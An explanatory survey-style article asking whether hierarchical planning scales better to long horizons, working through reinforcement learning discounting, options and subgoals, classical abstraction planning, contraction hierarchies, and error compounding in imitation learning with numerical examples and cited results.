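# Whether hierarchical planning scales better to long horizons

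## What are a long horizon and a hierarchical plan?

In hierarchical planning, an agent plans a long task in a few coarse steps, then breaks each one into finer steps. The agent may be a robot or a language model that operates software. The horizon is the number of steps from the start of a task to its end or reward, and many researchers expect hierarchy to help most when the horizon is long. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) share that expectation in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, but they say it is still unclear what good structure looks like or in which kinds of problem looking for it helps.

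Suppose a robot must cross an office building to fetch a mug from a kitchen 50 metres away. If it moves at one metre per second and its motors accept 20 commands a second, it needs 1,000 commands to reach the kitchen. Each command is a primitive action, the smallest action the robot can take. A flat agent chooses all 1,000 commands directly, one after another. A hierarchical agent first chooses a rough route, such as "corridor, double doors, kitchen", and then works out which commands will bring it to the corridor.

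### How far ahead an agent looks

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state (for the robot, its position and the angles of its joints), takes a primitive action and receives a numerical reward. The robot's reward is 1 when it reaches the mug and 0 at every other step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

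Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor g, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward by g once for every step of delay, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum, called the return:

return = r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the discount factor g as the probability that the task continues after each step. The task then lasts 1/(1−g) steps on average, which is called the effective horizon. With g = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is too short for the robot because a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth only about 0.00004. With g = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps and the same reward is worth about 0.37.

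Changing the discount factor g can reverse an agent's decision. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where going left gives a reward of 10 immediately and going right gives a reward of 200 four steps later. At g = 0.4 the agent goes left because the later reward is worth only 5.12, but at g = 0.5 that reward is worth 12.5, so the agent goes right.

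A long task does not always require looking far ahead, though. In another of their experiments, an agent had up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 items scattered over a grid, and the best discount factors corresponded to effective horizons of only 16 and 32 steps, presumably because heading for a nearby item is nearly always a decent move. So the length of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty. The effective horizon matters more, if we define it broadly as the number of successive decisions or updates over which a method must look ahead or pass information. Hierarchy is supposed to reduce this number.

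The agent passes information about reward back to earlier states through its value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given state or action. In the building, a good value function is high near the kitchen and falls with distance, so the robot only has to move towards higher values. Agents often learn this function by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step, the agent shifts its estimate for the state it has just left towards a target, which is the reward it received plus g times its estimate for the state it has reached. At first only the state next to the mug gets a useful correction, then the state before that one, and so on back to the start, along a chain of 1,000 updates. Because each target contains an estimate, errors can also pass down the chain. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) call this problem part of "the curse of horizon" in *Horizon Reduction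 Makes RL Scalable*.

One way to shorten the chain without a hierarchy is to use an n-step return, which adds up n real rewards before it relies on an estimate. With n = 10, the chain has 100 links instead of 1,000. The robot's policy stays flat and still picks every motor command. The drawback is that the target reflects whatever the robot did during those ten steps, including detours. Park and colleagues note that methods of this kind assume near-optimal behaviour within short segments of the data.

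### Two ways to add a level

A two-level agent has a high-level policy, which makes coarse choices about what to do next, and a low-level policy, which turns each choice into primitive actions. These coarse choices have many names, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "skills", "subtasks" and "abstract actions" among them. Most two-level agents follow one of two designs.

In the options design, the high level chooses from a set of lower-level policies called options. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined options as closed-loop policies for acting over a period of time; their examples include picking up an object and going to lunch. Formally, an option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks primitive actions while it runs, and a termination function that gives the probability of stopping in each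 state. For example, the option "walk down the corridor" might start anywhere in the corridor and stop at the double doors. "Closed-loop" means that the robot keeps observing as it walks, so it can steer around a colleague. It could not do this with a macro-action in the simplest sense, which is a fixed sequence of commands.

In the subgoal design, the high level chooses a state to reach, and a single goal-conditioned policy, which takes that state as an input, does all the low-level work. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) uses positions relative to the robot as subgoals and gives the low level its own reward, which rises as the robot gets closer to the subgoal.

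They tested a simple form of both designs, in which the high level makes a new choice every c steps, with c = 10 as the standard setting. The high level then learns from ten-step stretches, each consisting of the starting state, the option or subgoal it chose, the sum of the ten rewards, and the final state. For the robot in the building, 1,000 steps become 100 high-level decisions. Similarly, a discount factor g of 0.999 per command is about 0.99 per ten commands, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 decisions.

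The walk itself is no shorter, since the low level still issues all 1,000 commands. At c = 10, each high-level decision covers half a second and half a metre, roughly a stride. A plan such as "corridor, double doors, kitchen" needs options that run for hundreds of steps. With those, Klissarov and colleagues observe, hundreds of primitive steps may reduce to a handful of decisions. That depends on having suitable options, and *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same condition for shortening the horizon.

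Long commitments also have a drawback, because a chance event may make another subtask the better choice before the current one is finished. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives exact results for a small grid example. An agent that learned and acted under the rule that it must finish each subtask before choosing again needed 12 steps on average. The same agent needed 11 when it could reconsider at every step. An agent with a high-level policy optimised for reconsidering needed 8.

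### Three claims, and a reason for doubt

"Scales better" can mean that search takes less computation, because the robot compares a few routes between rooms instead of sequences of 1,000 motor commands. It can also mean that learning is easier, because credit for a reward has to be assigned to fewer decisions and because trying "go to the far door" explores more of the building than random joint movements do. Or it can mean that execution is more reliable, so that the robot reaches the kitchen more often once it has set off, because it can correct small errors at each subgoal.

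Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and a component can help with one and hurt another. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill makes learning easier because the agent doesn't have to learn the motor control. But if a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the rigid skill may fail where a more flexible low-level policy would have succeeded.

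There is also a theoretical reason to wonder why hierarchy should help at all. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Gazi and colleagues restate the standard result that when such a problem is discounted, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. That policy is flat, like an enormous table that lists the best motor command for every state the robot could be in. A robot that follows the table crosses the building as well as any robot could, without representing corridors or doors. A hierarchical agent also has to issue motor commands, so it can match the table but never beat it, and it will do worse if its options leave out a movement that the best route needs.

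The result holds only if the agent observes the full state. A robot that cannot see through walls may need to remember which doors it found locked, and a subgoal kept from an earlier decision can serve as a crude memory. Defining the state as the entire history so far always makes the problem Markov again, but this state may be too large to use in practice.

In a fully observed Markov problem, any benefit of hierarchy must come from search, learning or limited resources. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to programming, where someone with abundant time and a single task might do best in assembly language, but most large software projects would be infeasible without higher-level languages. Nachum and colleagues also asked why hierarchy helps, and traced most of the gain in their own experiments to better exploration. The savings from a good hierarchy must also exceed the data and computation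 needed to discover it, which can be more than a flat agent needs to solve the problem.

### What a fair test looks like

A few test environments recur throughout this literature. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints must walk through a maze to a goal. *D4RL* (2020) made it a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour), in which the robot receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides 8 types of environment and 85 datasets for learning to reach many goals offline, and its AntMaze tasks run to about 1,000 steps. In Push-T, a pusher with a single point of contact moves a T-shaped block onto a target. A trial usually counts as a success when the block covers more than 95% of the target within 300 steps, as in *Behavioral Denoising* (2026).

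Push-T is short by comparison, and in simulation it is no longer hard. Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026), in *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, had an AI coding agent write a controller that succeeded in all 200 trials, while a policy learned from human demonstrations had a success rate of 62.5%. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which popularised the task, also includes a real-robot version with a second stage in which the robot must move its arm to an end zone.

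In any environment, a fair comparison gives the flat and hierarchical agents the same data and computation, and it counts the work needed to find the hierarchy. The flat agent needs as much tuning as the hierarchical one, including tuning of the discount factor. Nachum and colleagues, for instance, discounted once per high-level decision, so with the same discount factor, their high level had a horizon ten times longer than that of an agent that discounts at every primitive step.

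*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* is a good example of the work needed to show that a long horizon is what makes a method fail. Park and colleagues trained their methods on up to a billion recorded steps. They tried a flat method with networks up to 35 times larger and varied the learning rate, the network type and other settings before attributing its poor results to the horizon. They also built a toy problem, a chain of states in which every wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They lengthened the chain from 256 to 4,096 states to see how performance changed.

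Varying the length matters because a hierarchical agent may win by the same margin at every length, in which case it is better but does not scale better. The OGBench results for AntMaze show how much the verdict can also depend on the flat rival. Park and colleagues tuned each method to a similar degree. HIQL is a two-level method, GCIVL is a flat method with the same type of value function, and CRL is a flat method that learns its values in a different way. Success rates on the standard recordings were:

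| Maze | GCIVL (flat) | CRL (flat) | HIQL (two-level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 72% | 95% | 96% |
| Large | 16% | 83% | 91% |
| Giant | 0% | 16% | 65% |

Comparing HIQL with GCIVL best isolates the effect of the second level, because their value functions match. HIQL leads GCIVL by 75 points on the large maze, but CRL closes most of that gap without hierarchy. HIQL's lead over CRL grows from 1 point to 8 and then to 49, as we would expect if hierarchy scaled better. Its lead over GCIVL goes from 24 to 75 and then to 65, but the final drop means little because GCIVL's score had already reached zero and could not fall further.

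## Why should planning in levels make search cheaper?

Suppose an agent has b possible actions at every step and the shortest solution is d steps long. There are b^d action sequences of that length. With b = 3 and d = 20, an agent that tries every sequence has to try 3,486,784,401 of them.

Now suppose someone tells the agent three places to pass through, five steps apart. Counting the goal, it has k = 4 subgoals and can search for each stretch separately. Each search covers at most b^(d/k) sequences, so the total is

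k · b^(d/k) = 4 × 3⁵ = 972

The work falls by a factor of about 3.6 million. Choices within one search multiply, whereas the costs of separate searches only add.

This total stays proportional to the horizon only if the number of subgoals grows along with it. If the task doubles to 40 steps and the agent still has only four stretches, each is ten steps long and the total rises to 236,196, which is 243 times the original. If the agent instead gets eight stretches of five steps, the total is 1,944, exactly double the original.

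An agent rarely knows its subgoals in advance. Suppose it has ten candidates at each of the three junctions. It searches for a path to each candidate, keeps one that it can reach and moves on. This takes 10 + 10 + 10 + 1 = 31 short searches, or 7,533 sequences, compared with 3.5 billion for the flat search. This count assumes that any candidate the agent can reach also leads on to the goal. Without that assumption, the agent can check every pair of neighbouring candidates, which takes 10 + 100 + 100 + 10 = 220 searches, or 53,460 sequences. Bad candidates therefore add little searching as long as there are good ones among them. If no candidate works, the agent has to fall back on the flat search.

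Comparing against b^d can also overstate the benefit of hierarchy, because many sequences of actions lead to the same place. A robot that steps left and then forward usually ends up in the same place as one that steps forward and then left. A flat planner that keeps track of the positions it has reached can skip these repeats, so in a building with 450 positions it has only 450 to examine.

### Planning with the details left out

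One way to get subgoals is to solve a simplified version of the problem first. Sacerdoti (1974) did this in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* with ABSTRIPS, which modified an earlier planner called STRIPS. In such planners, every action has effects, as well as preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it. For example, the robot can go from the corridor to the kitchen if it is in the corridor, if a door connects the two and if that door is open.

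ABSTRIPS ranks preconditions by importance and first plans with only the most important ones. If it ignores whether doors are open, its first plan is just a list of rooms. It then brings back the ignored preconditions and inserts actions to satisfy them, such as opening a door before going through it. The states along the rough plan serve as subgoals for the detailed one. Sacerdoti reported significant gains in problem-solving power on a set of examples.

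Another approach gives the planner longer moves called macro-operators, which are ready-made sequences of actions. Korf (1985) proposed that a program could find these by search, without expert knowledge of the domain. A macro-operator may temporarily undo an earlier subgoal, as long as it restores that subgoal by the end. This helps in puzzles such as Rubik's Cube, where it is hard to place one piece without disturbing the others.

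*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1994) explains that Korf showed in 1987 that hierarchies of macro-operators could speed up search exponentially, using a number of levels that grows only logarithmically. A plan made of macro-operators is like a train journey, where the traveller only has to work out how to reach the first station and how to get from the last one to the destination. An ABSTRIPS plan has a gap to fill between each step and the next, so Korf's analysis doesn't directly apply to it.

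Knoblock (1991), in *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving*, supplied the analysis for plans with many gaps and found that the search could shrink from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, give a short derivation. Let the solution have n steps, and let a single abstract level produce a rough plan of √n steps, with √n gaps that each take √n steps to fill. The total cost is then

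(√n + 1) · b^√n

With b = 3 and n = 16, this is 5 × 81 = 405, compared with 43 million for the flat search. Unlike the 972 above, the 405 includes the work of finding the subgoals.

With more levels, each one makes the plan k times longer, and filling any gap costs b^k, which doesn't depend on n. The number of gaps over all levels is 1 + k + k² + …, which comes to (n − 1)/(k − 1). For b = 3 and k = 4, the costs are:

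| Steps in the solution | Levels | Flat search | Planning in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 43 million | 405 |
| 64 | 3 | 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 1,701 |
| 256 | 4 | 1.4 × 10¹²² | 6,885 |

At best, hierarchy could make the planner's work grow in proportion to the length of the solution, so a solution four times longer would take about four times the work.

Knoblock's result depends on five assumptions. The number of levels must grow with the logarithm of the solution length, and each level must lengthen the plan by the same factor. The gaps must be equally hard to fill. The finished plan can be longer than the shortest one by at most a constant factor. Finally, the planner must never have to revise a decision made in another gap or at a higher level.

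Bacchus and Yang show that with a fixed number of levels L, the exponent shrinks from n to the L-th root of n, so search takes much less computation but remains exponential. They add that it is often hard to create more levels as problems grow, for instance when a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks.

The Tower of Hanoi meets all five assumptions. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The most abstract version contains only the largest disk, and each further level adds the next largest. When Montgomery and Durfee timed a planner on the puzzle, planning time grew exponentially with puzzle size without abstraction, but only in proportion to solution length with abstraction.

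The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient example, but probably not a typical one. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, object that it is unrealistic because even its shortest solutions grow exponentially with the number of disks. According to *Abstracting the tower of hanoi*, the benefit of abstraction also depends largely on how much of the original search space a planner would have explored without it. Hierarchy looks best when compared with breadth-first search, which explores the whole space, but few problem solvers search that exhaustively.

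### When the planner cannot complete a rough plan

Much depends on the last of Knoblock's assumptions. Bacchus and Yang study the part about levels, which they call the downward refinement property. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever the problem has a solution, the planner can fill in the details of every abstract plan without going back to choose another. If the double doors are merely closed, the robot's planner can complete "corridor, double doors, kitchen" by adding an action that opens them. If they are locked and there is no key, the plan doesn't fail until the detailed level, and the planner then has to look for another route.

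Bacchus and Yang calculated how much search a planner does on average when some abstract plans can't be refined. In their model, each abstract plan has B possible refinements at the next level down, and p is the probability that the planner can refine a given plan. When p = 1, the model gives Knoblock's linear result. When p is between 1/B and 1, each added level multiplies the search by roughly pB. If B = 10 and p = 0.5, each level multiplies it by about five, so adding levels can make planning slower.

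Search becomes fast again when p is below 1/B, because bad plans fail almost immediately. Bacchus and Yang found little practical use for this, since B is usually large and few hierarchies have a p that low. Search is slow at intermediate values of p, where many plans look sound until the planner has done most of the work. For the same reason, hierarchies usually do better when they put risky decisions first. For example, a planner should check for locked doors before it works out how to steer around the furniture.

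The gaps must also be independent. With b = 3, searching two separate gaps of five steps means trying 2 × 243 = 486 sequences. If each attempt at the second gap can force a new solution to the first, the number can reach 3¹⁰ = 59,049. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* reports that the original program's method of building hierarchies implicitly assumes that the details are independent, and that it can slow the planner down when they are not. For example, a robot with only one free hand can't plan how to open a door separately from how to carry a tray, because both use that hand.

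In experiments with ABSTRIPS and a later planner, Bacchus and Yang found that abstraction helped only when the planner could complete most of its abstract plans. When the planner could not, abstraction sometimes made it less efficient. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* acknowledges that the assumptions behind the linear result would be hard to guarantee in general.

A program can still look for hierarchies that come close. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) presented ALPINE, which builds a separate hierarchy for each problem. Doors are a detail when the task is to move boxes between rooms, but not when the goal is to close a particular door. ALPINE ensures that filling in details never undoes what the abstract plan has achieved, but it may be impossible to fill them in. In the test domains, ALPINE built a hierarchy in 0.3 to 4.5 seconds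 of computation, and the planner then found shorter solutions with much less search than without abstraction.

### A hierarchy that makes planning exponentially worse

Even the downward refinement property does not guarantee that planning in levels reduces search. Bäckström and Jonsson proved this with an artificial problem, which we can picture as a panel of n switches, arranged in pairs of A and B and all initially off. The goal is to have both switches of the last pair on. The agent can flip the switches of the first pair at any time. In every later pair, it can flip A only while both switches of the preceding pair are off, and B only while both are on.

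With two pairs, the best plan has four moves: A₂, A₁, B₁, B₂. An agent that flips B₂ before A₂ needs six, because it must turn the first pair on, flip B₂, turn the first pair off and flip A₂.

Bäckström and Jonsson compared two hierarchies that both start with the last pair and add one switch per level. One adds A before B in each pair, and the other adds B before A. The planner handles the switches in the order the hierarchy adds them. The order matters because of the conditions for flipping a switch, but these concern earlier pairs, which the upper levels leave out. At lower levels, the planner can only insert moves between the ones it has already chosen.

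In the good hierarchy, each pair adds two moves to the plan, so the plan has n moves. In the bad one, each pair forces the planner to turn the preceding pair on and then off again, and each of these operations requires the same thing of the pair before that. The length L(n) therefore follows the rule

L(n) = 2 + 2·L(n − 2), with L(2) = 2

which gives 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 moves. With 20 switches, the good hierarchy leads to a plan of 20 moves and the bad one to a plan of 2,046. Search time grows in the same way, and a robot would also have to carry out all 2,046 moves. A standard flat planner with a simple rule of thumb solves the problem in polynomial time.

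Both hierarchies have the downward refinement property, meaning the planner can complete every abstract plan in either one. The property therefore can't be used to choose between them, and ALPINE's basic procedure picks one arbitrarily. Knoblock replied to Bäckström and Jonsson that the full ALPINE program has a rule that merges some of the levels in this case, and that merging them is right. They answered that the problem returns if the goal includes every switch.

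Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that choosing the best of the hierarchies ALPINE could produce is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find the best hierarchy in all cases, or even guarantee one within a constant factor of the best. The same difficulty arises when agents have to find good options. These worst-case results show that a poor hierarchy can do more harm than wasting a little time, but they don't show how often real problems resemble the switches, and Bäckström and Jonsson regard ALPINE as a powerful tool in many cases.

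### Decompositions that people write

If good hierarchies are hard to compute, people can write them by hand. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the planner starts from a task such as "fetch the mug" instead of a description of the goal state. A person supplies methods that break each compound task into smaller ones. One method might break "fetch the mug" into "go to the kitchen", "pick up the mug" and "come back". "Go to the kitchen" might have two methods, one through the corridor and one by the stairs. The planner chooses among the methods, checks that the choices fit together and continues until only primitive actions remain.

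Planning in levels can shrink the search enormously. If a job has four tasks with two prewritten methods each, and every method leads directly to a fixed list of actions, the planner has 16 plans to consider, however long the lists are. Most of this reduction comes from the person who wrote the methods. The planner will never find a shortcut through a loading bay if no method includes it.

The task-network format alone does not make planning easy. In its general form, HTN planning is undecidable, meaning no program can always determine whether a solution exists. This is because a method may break a task into parts that include the same task again, so a plan can expand without limit, and the parts of different tasks may interleave. Forbidding such recursion, or requiring the parts to run in a fixed order, makes the problem decidable, but it still ranges from NP-complete to far harder, depending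 on the restrictions. HTN planners work well when the methods leave few choices open.

### Why road maps suit hierarchy so well

Route planning is the clearest success for hierarchical search. The usual flat method, Dijkstra's algorithm, explores junctions in order of their distance from the start and settles each one at most once, so it is a much stronger baseline than a search through b^d sequences. It may still take several seconds to answer one query on a large road network, according to *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026).

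Geisberger, Sanders and colleagues introduced a faster method in *Contraction Hierarchies* (2008). A program first ranks all junctions by importance, then removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. Suppose it removes a village junction that lies two minutes from one neighbour and three minutes from another. If the fastest way between the neighbours runs through the village, the program adds a five-minute shortcut between them. If another route is at least as fast, the program adds no shortcut. The fastest travel times between the remaining junctions stay the same.

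To answer a query, the program searches forwards from the start and backwards from the destination, and both searches move only towards more important junctions. They meet at the most important junction on a fastest route, and the program then replaces the shortcuts with the roads they represent. Geisberger and colleagues prove in *Exact Routing in Large Road Networks using Contraction Hierarchies* that the result is always a fastest route. A query visits only a few hundred junctions, even on a map of a continent.

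The structure of road networks explains much of the speedup from planning in levels. A few roads carry most long-distance traffic, so a planner can ignore the others when it is far from the start and destination, as Sanders and Schultes do in *Engineering Highway Hierarchies*. Most junctions connect to just a few others nearby, so removing one rarely requires adding many shortcuts. Ferries link distant places, which slows the local checks for whether a shortcut is needed. On denser networks, Geisberger and colleagues recommend removing junctions this way, called contraction, only as a first stage, followed by a different search method on the remaining core.

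Contraction hierarchies also avoid the main failure of abstract planning. Each shortcut stands for a path that the program has already found, with its exact travel time, so the program can always expand a route made of shortcuts into a full route with the same travel time. The map is also accurate, whereas a planner's learned model of the world may not be. Because the network changes slowly, the program can prepare it once and reuse the result for millions of queries. Finding the best ranking of junctions is NP-hard here too, but simple rules of thumb produce a good one. When traffic jams change travel times, the method has to adapt its shortcuts or work around the affected ones.

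### How much do rooms save?

In *Online Learning and Planning in Cognitive Hierarchies*, Hengst, Pagnucco and colleagues (2023) give a more modest example, a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in a building with five similar rooms. The lower level learns by trial and error to move to each door, and the upper level plans a route between rooms. They calculate the effort of learning, which they assume grows with the square of the number of states, but the same reasoning applies to search.

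The building has 450 states, 90 in each room. A flat learner therefore has a cost of 450² = 202,500. Learning the five rooms separately and then planning between them costs

5 × 90² + 5² = 40,525

which is about five times less. Because the rooms are alike, the robot can also learn one room and reuse the result in the others. The cost falls to 90² + 5² = 8,125, about 25 times less than for the flat learner. So splitting the problem accounts for only a fivefold saving, and the other factor of five comes from the similarity of the rooms. A building with five quite different rooms would not offer it.

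The hierarchical learner's advantage grows with the size of the building. For ten such rooms, the same formula gives 810,000 for a flat learner and 8,200 for the hierarchical one, a saving of almost a hundredfold. Without reuse, the saving would be tenfold.

However, the formula overstates the hierarchy's advantage. It counts each room only once, although the lower level keeps separate value estimates for seven destinations (six doors and the goal). If each set of estimates required the full 8,100, the saving in the five-room building would shrink from 25-fold to less than fourfold. The real figure is probably in between, because the robot can use what it learns about how it moves for all seven destinations. In simulation, averaged over ten runs, the robot learned a short route sooner with the hierarchy than without it.

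The upper level also needs an estimate of how much work each route requires of the lower level. In this building, one route passes through fewer doorways and another covers less distance. A planner that only counted rooms would always choose the route with fewer doorways. Hengst and colleagues pass learned estimates of the work up to the planner. It then picks the shorter route when the robot's wheels slip a little, and the one with fewer doorways when they slip a lot and getting through a door takes several attempts. They found the best route in this example, but in general a hierarchical learner can guarantee only what they call recursive optimality, which means that each part is as good as it can be for its own subgoal. The robot may still leave one room by the nearest door and end up badly placed for the next.

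## Does splitting a task into parts stop errors from accumulating?

A plan that takes little work to find can still fail when the robot carries it out. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, steps fail independently, and one failure ruins the task. The robot's chance of completing 100 steps is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Grouping the steps into ten subtasks of ten doesn't change this. Each subtask succeeds 90.4% of the time, and 0.904¹⁰ is 37% again.

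If the robot checks its work after each subtask and can repeat a failed subtask once, it loses a subtask only when both attempts fail. That happens 0.9% of the time, so the whole task succeeds 91% of the time. If the robot checks only at the end and can repeat the whole task once, it succeeds 60% of the time. It also takes more steps, about 163 on average compared with at most 110, because each retry is 100 steps long instead of ten. The gain comes from checking and recovery. Dividing the task creates convenient places for both, but the designer still has to add them.

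Simon (1962) made a similar argument in *The Architecture of Complexity*, using two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and must put down their work whenever the phone rings. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart each time. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only a few parts when the phone rings. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Counting every part that each man has to fit gives a ratio nearer 2,000 (2.3 million parts against 1,174). Hora doesn't need anyone to check his work, because a finished subassembly holds together by itself, and he can retry as often as he likes.

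Failures are harder to detect or undo in most robot tasks. If the robot's check misses half of the failures, the success rate falls from 91% to 58%. The robot must also be able to undo a failed attempt, which it can do after missing a door handle but not after dropping the mug. Longer tasks can also need more retries. Over 1,000 steps, with a check every ten steps, the robot succeeds 40% of the time with one retry per subtask and 92% with two.

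The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs of the same tasks. All runs of a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails because it doesn't know how to do something will probably fail again.

The 99% may not stay constant either. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposes that a constant failure rate may explain why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Each agent would then have a half-life, which for the robot above is 69 steps. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each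 with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate.

In four experiments with two language models, Zhao instead compared accuracy on the same first steps in shorter and longer tasks. Doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the first ones every time, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the main cause. Splitting a task might therefore help even without checks, if an agent makes fewer errors when it sees only its own part. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% would raise the robot's overall success rate from 37% to 61%.

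### When one mistake leads to another

An error can also make later errors more likely. This is a familiar problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. If a robot trained this way drifts towards a wall that no demonstrator approached, it has no example of what to do there and may well drift further.

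Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound. Let T be the number of steps and let ε be the probability that the policy errs in a state the expert would visit. In the worst case, the first error leaves the robot lost for the rest of the task. An error can happen at any of T steps and spoil up to T steps, so if each step costs at most 1,

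extra cost ≤ T²ε

With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 1 for a task of 100 steps and 100 for a task of 1,000 steps. In some problems, the accumulated error does grow this fast.

The added cost of errors grows more slowly with the horizon T if mistakes are easy to correct. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a policy with error rate ε in the states it reaches itself, the bound on the total added cost becomes uTε, which is linear in T when u is small. To train such a policy, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. This gives the learner examples of recovery without making the policy hierarchical.

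Subgoals could help in a similar way. If the robot returned to a familiar state at each of k evenly spaced subgoals, it would face k short tasks, with a total bound of

k · (T/k)² · ε = T²ε/k

With 100 subgoals, the bound is 100 times smaller. But a robot that reaches the double doors at an odd angle may start the next stretch in a state that no recording covers. The formula holds only if the low-level policy can correct such errors.

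### When the quadratic growth is avoidable

Errors in behaviour cloning don't always grow quadratically, even without an expert to correct the policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it gave less probability to the expert's action. The sum of these penalties over a recording measures how improbable the policy makes the whole sequence of actions, so training controls errors over entire trajectories.

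Their result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy. If the learner uses the same policy at every step and the total reward has a fixed range, the number of recordings it needs does not grow with the horizon. If the agent can earn a reward at every step, the loss grows linearly with the horizon for an expert that always acts the same way in the same state. The loss grows quadratically again if the learner has to learn a separate policy for every step. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse when the number of recordings was fixed and rewards were scaled to the same range.

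*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the horizon matters again if the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with sequences of H steps and one rare situation that occurs with probability 1/H. Penalties in the rare situation add up over all H steps, so training fits it at the expense of the common one. Even with unlimited data, the learned policy is about H times worse than the best policy the learner could have chosen.

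For the simple sequence models they studied, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient method that reduces this factor to roughly √H. They also proved, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, that no efficient method restricted to the same models can do better in general. Their method changes how the learner weighs its data, without adding levels of hierarchy.

### Small errors in continuous movement

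A robot imitating an expert can match it exactly when choosing among a few actions, but is nearly always slightly off when setting motor forces. If each step magnifies a deviation by 10%, one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even in control problems that look harmless.

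A common remedy is action chunking. The policy predicts several actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before observing again. A chunk is a macro-action, but the agent doesn't need a separate level to choose it.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that chunking, or carrying out several actions before observing again, prevents errors from growing exponentially when the robot's dynamics are stable. Dynamics are stable if differences between two runs fade when both receive the same commands. An imitator that reacts to every observation can destroy this stability with its own faulty corrections, while sufficiently long chunks give the differences time to fade. Chunking does not offer this protection when the dynamics are unstable. In that case, Zhang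 and colleagues add noise while the expert acts, so that the recordings include the expert's recoveries.

In some robots, the policy chooses a position for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and counteracts small disturbances. Hierarchy does stop errors from growing in these robots, because the controller keeps measuring the arm's position and correcting it.

It is tempting to credit chunking to its shorter horizon, since a robot that acts in chunks of ten makes a tenth as many decisions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this with delayed policies. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier, so the number of decisions stays the same. These were the success rates on four sets of simulated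 manipulation tasks:

| Tasks | Latest observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

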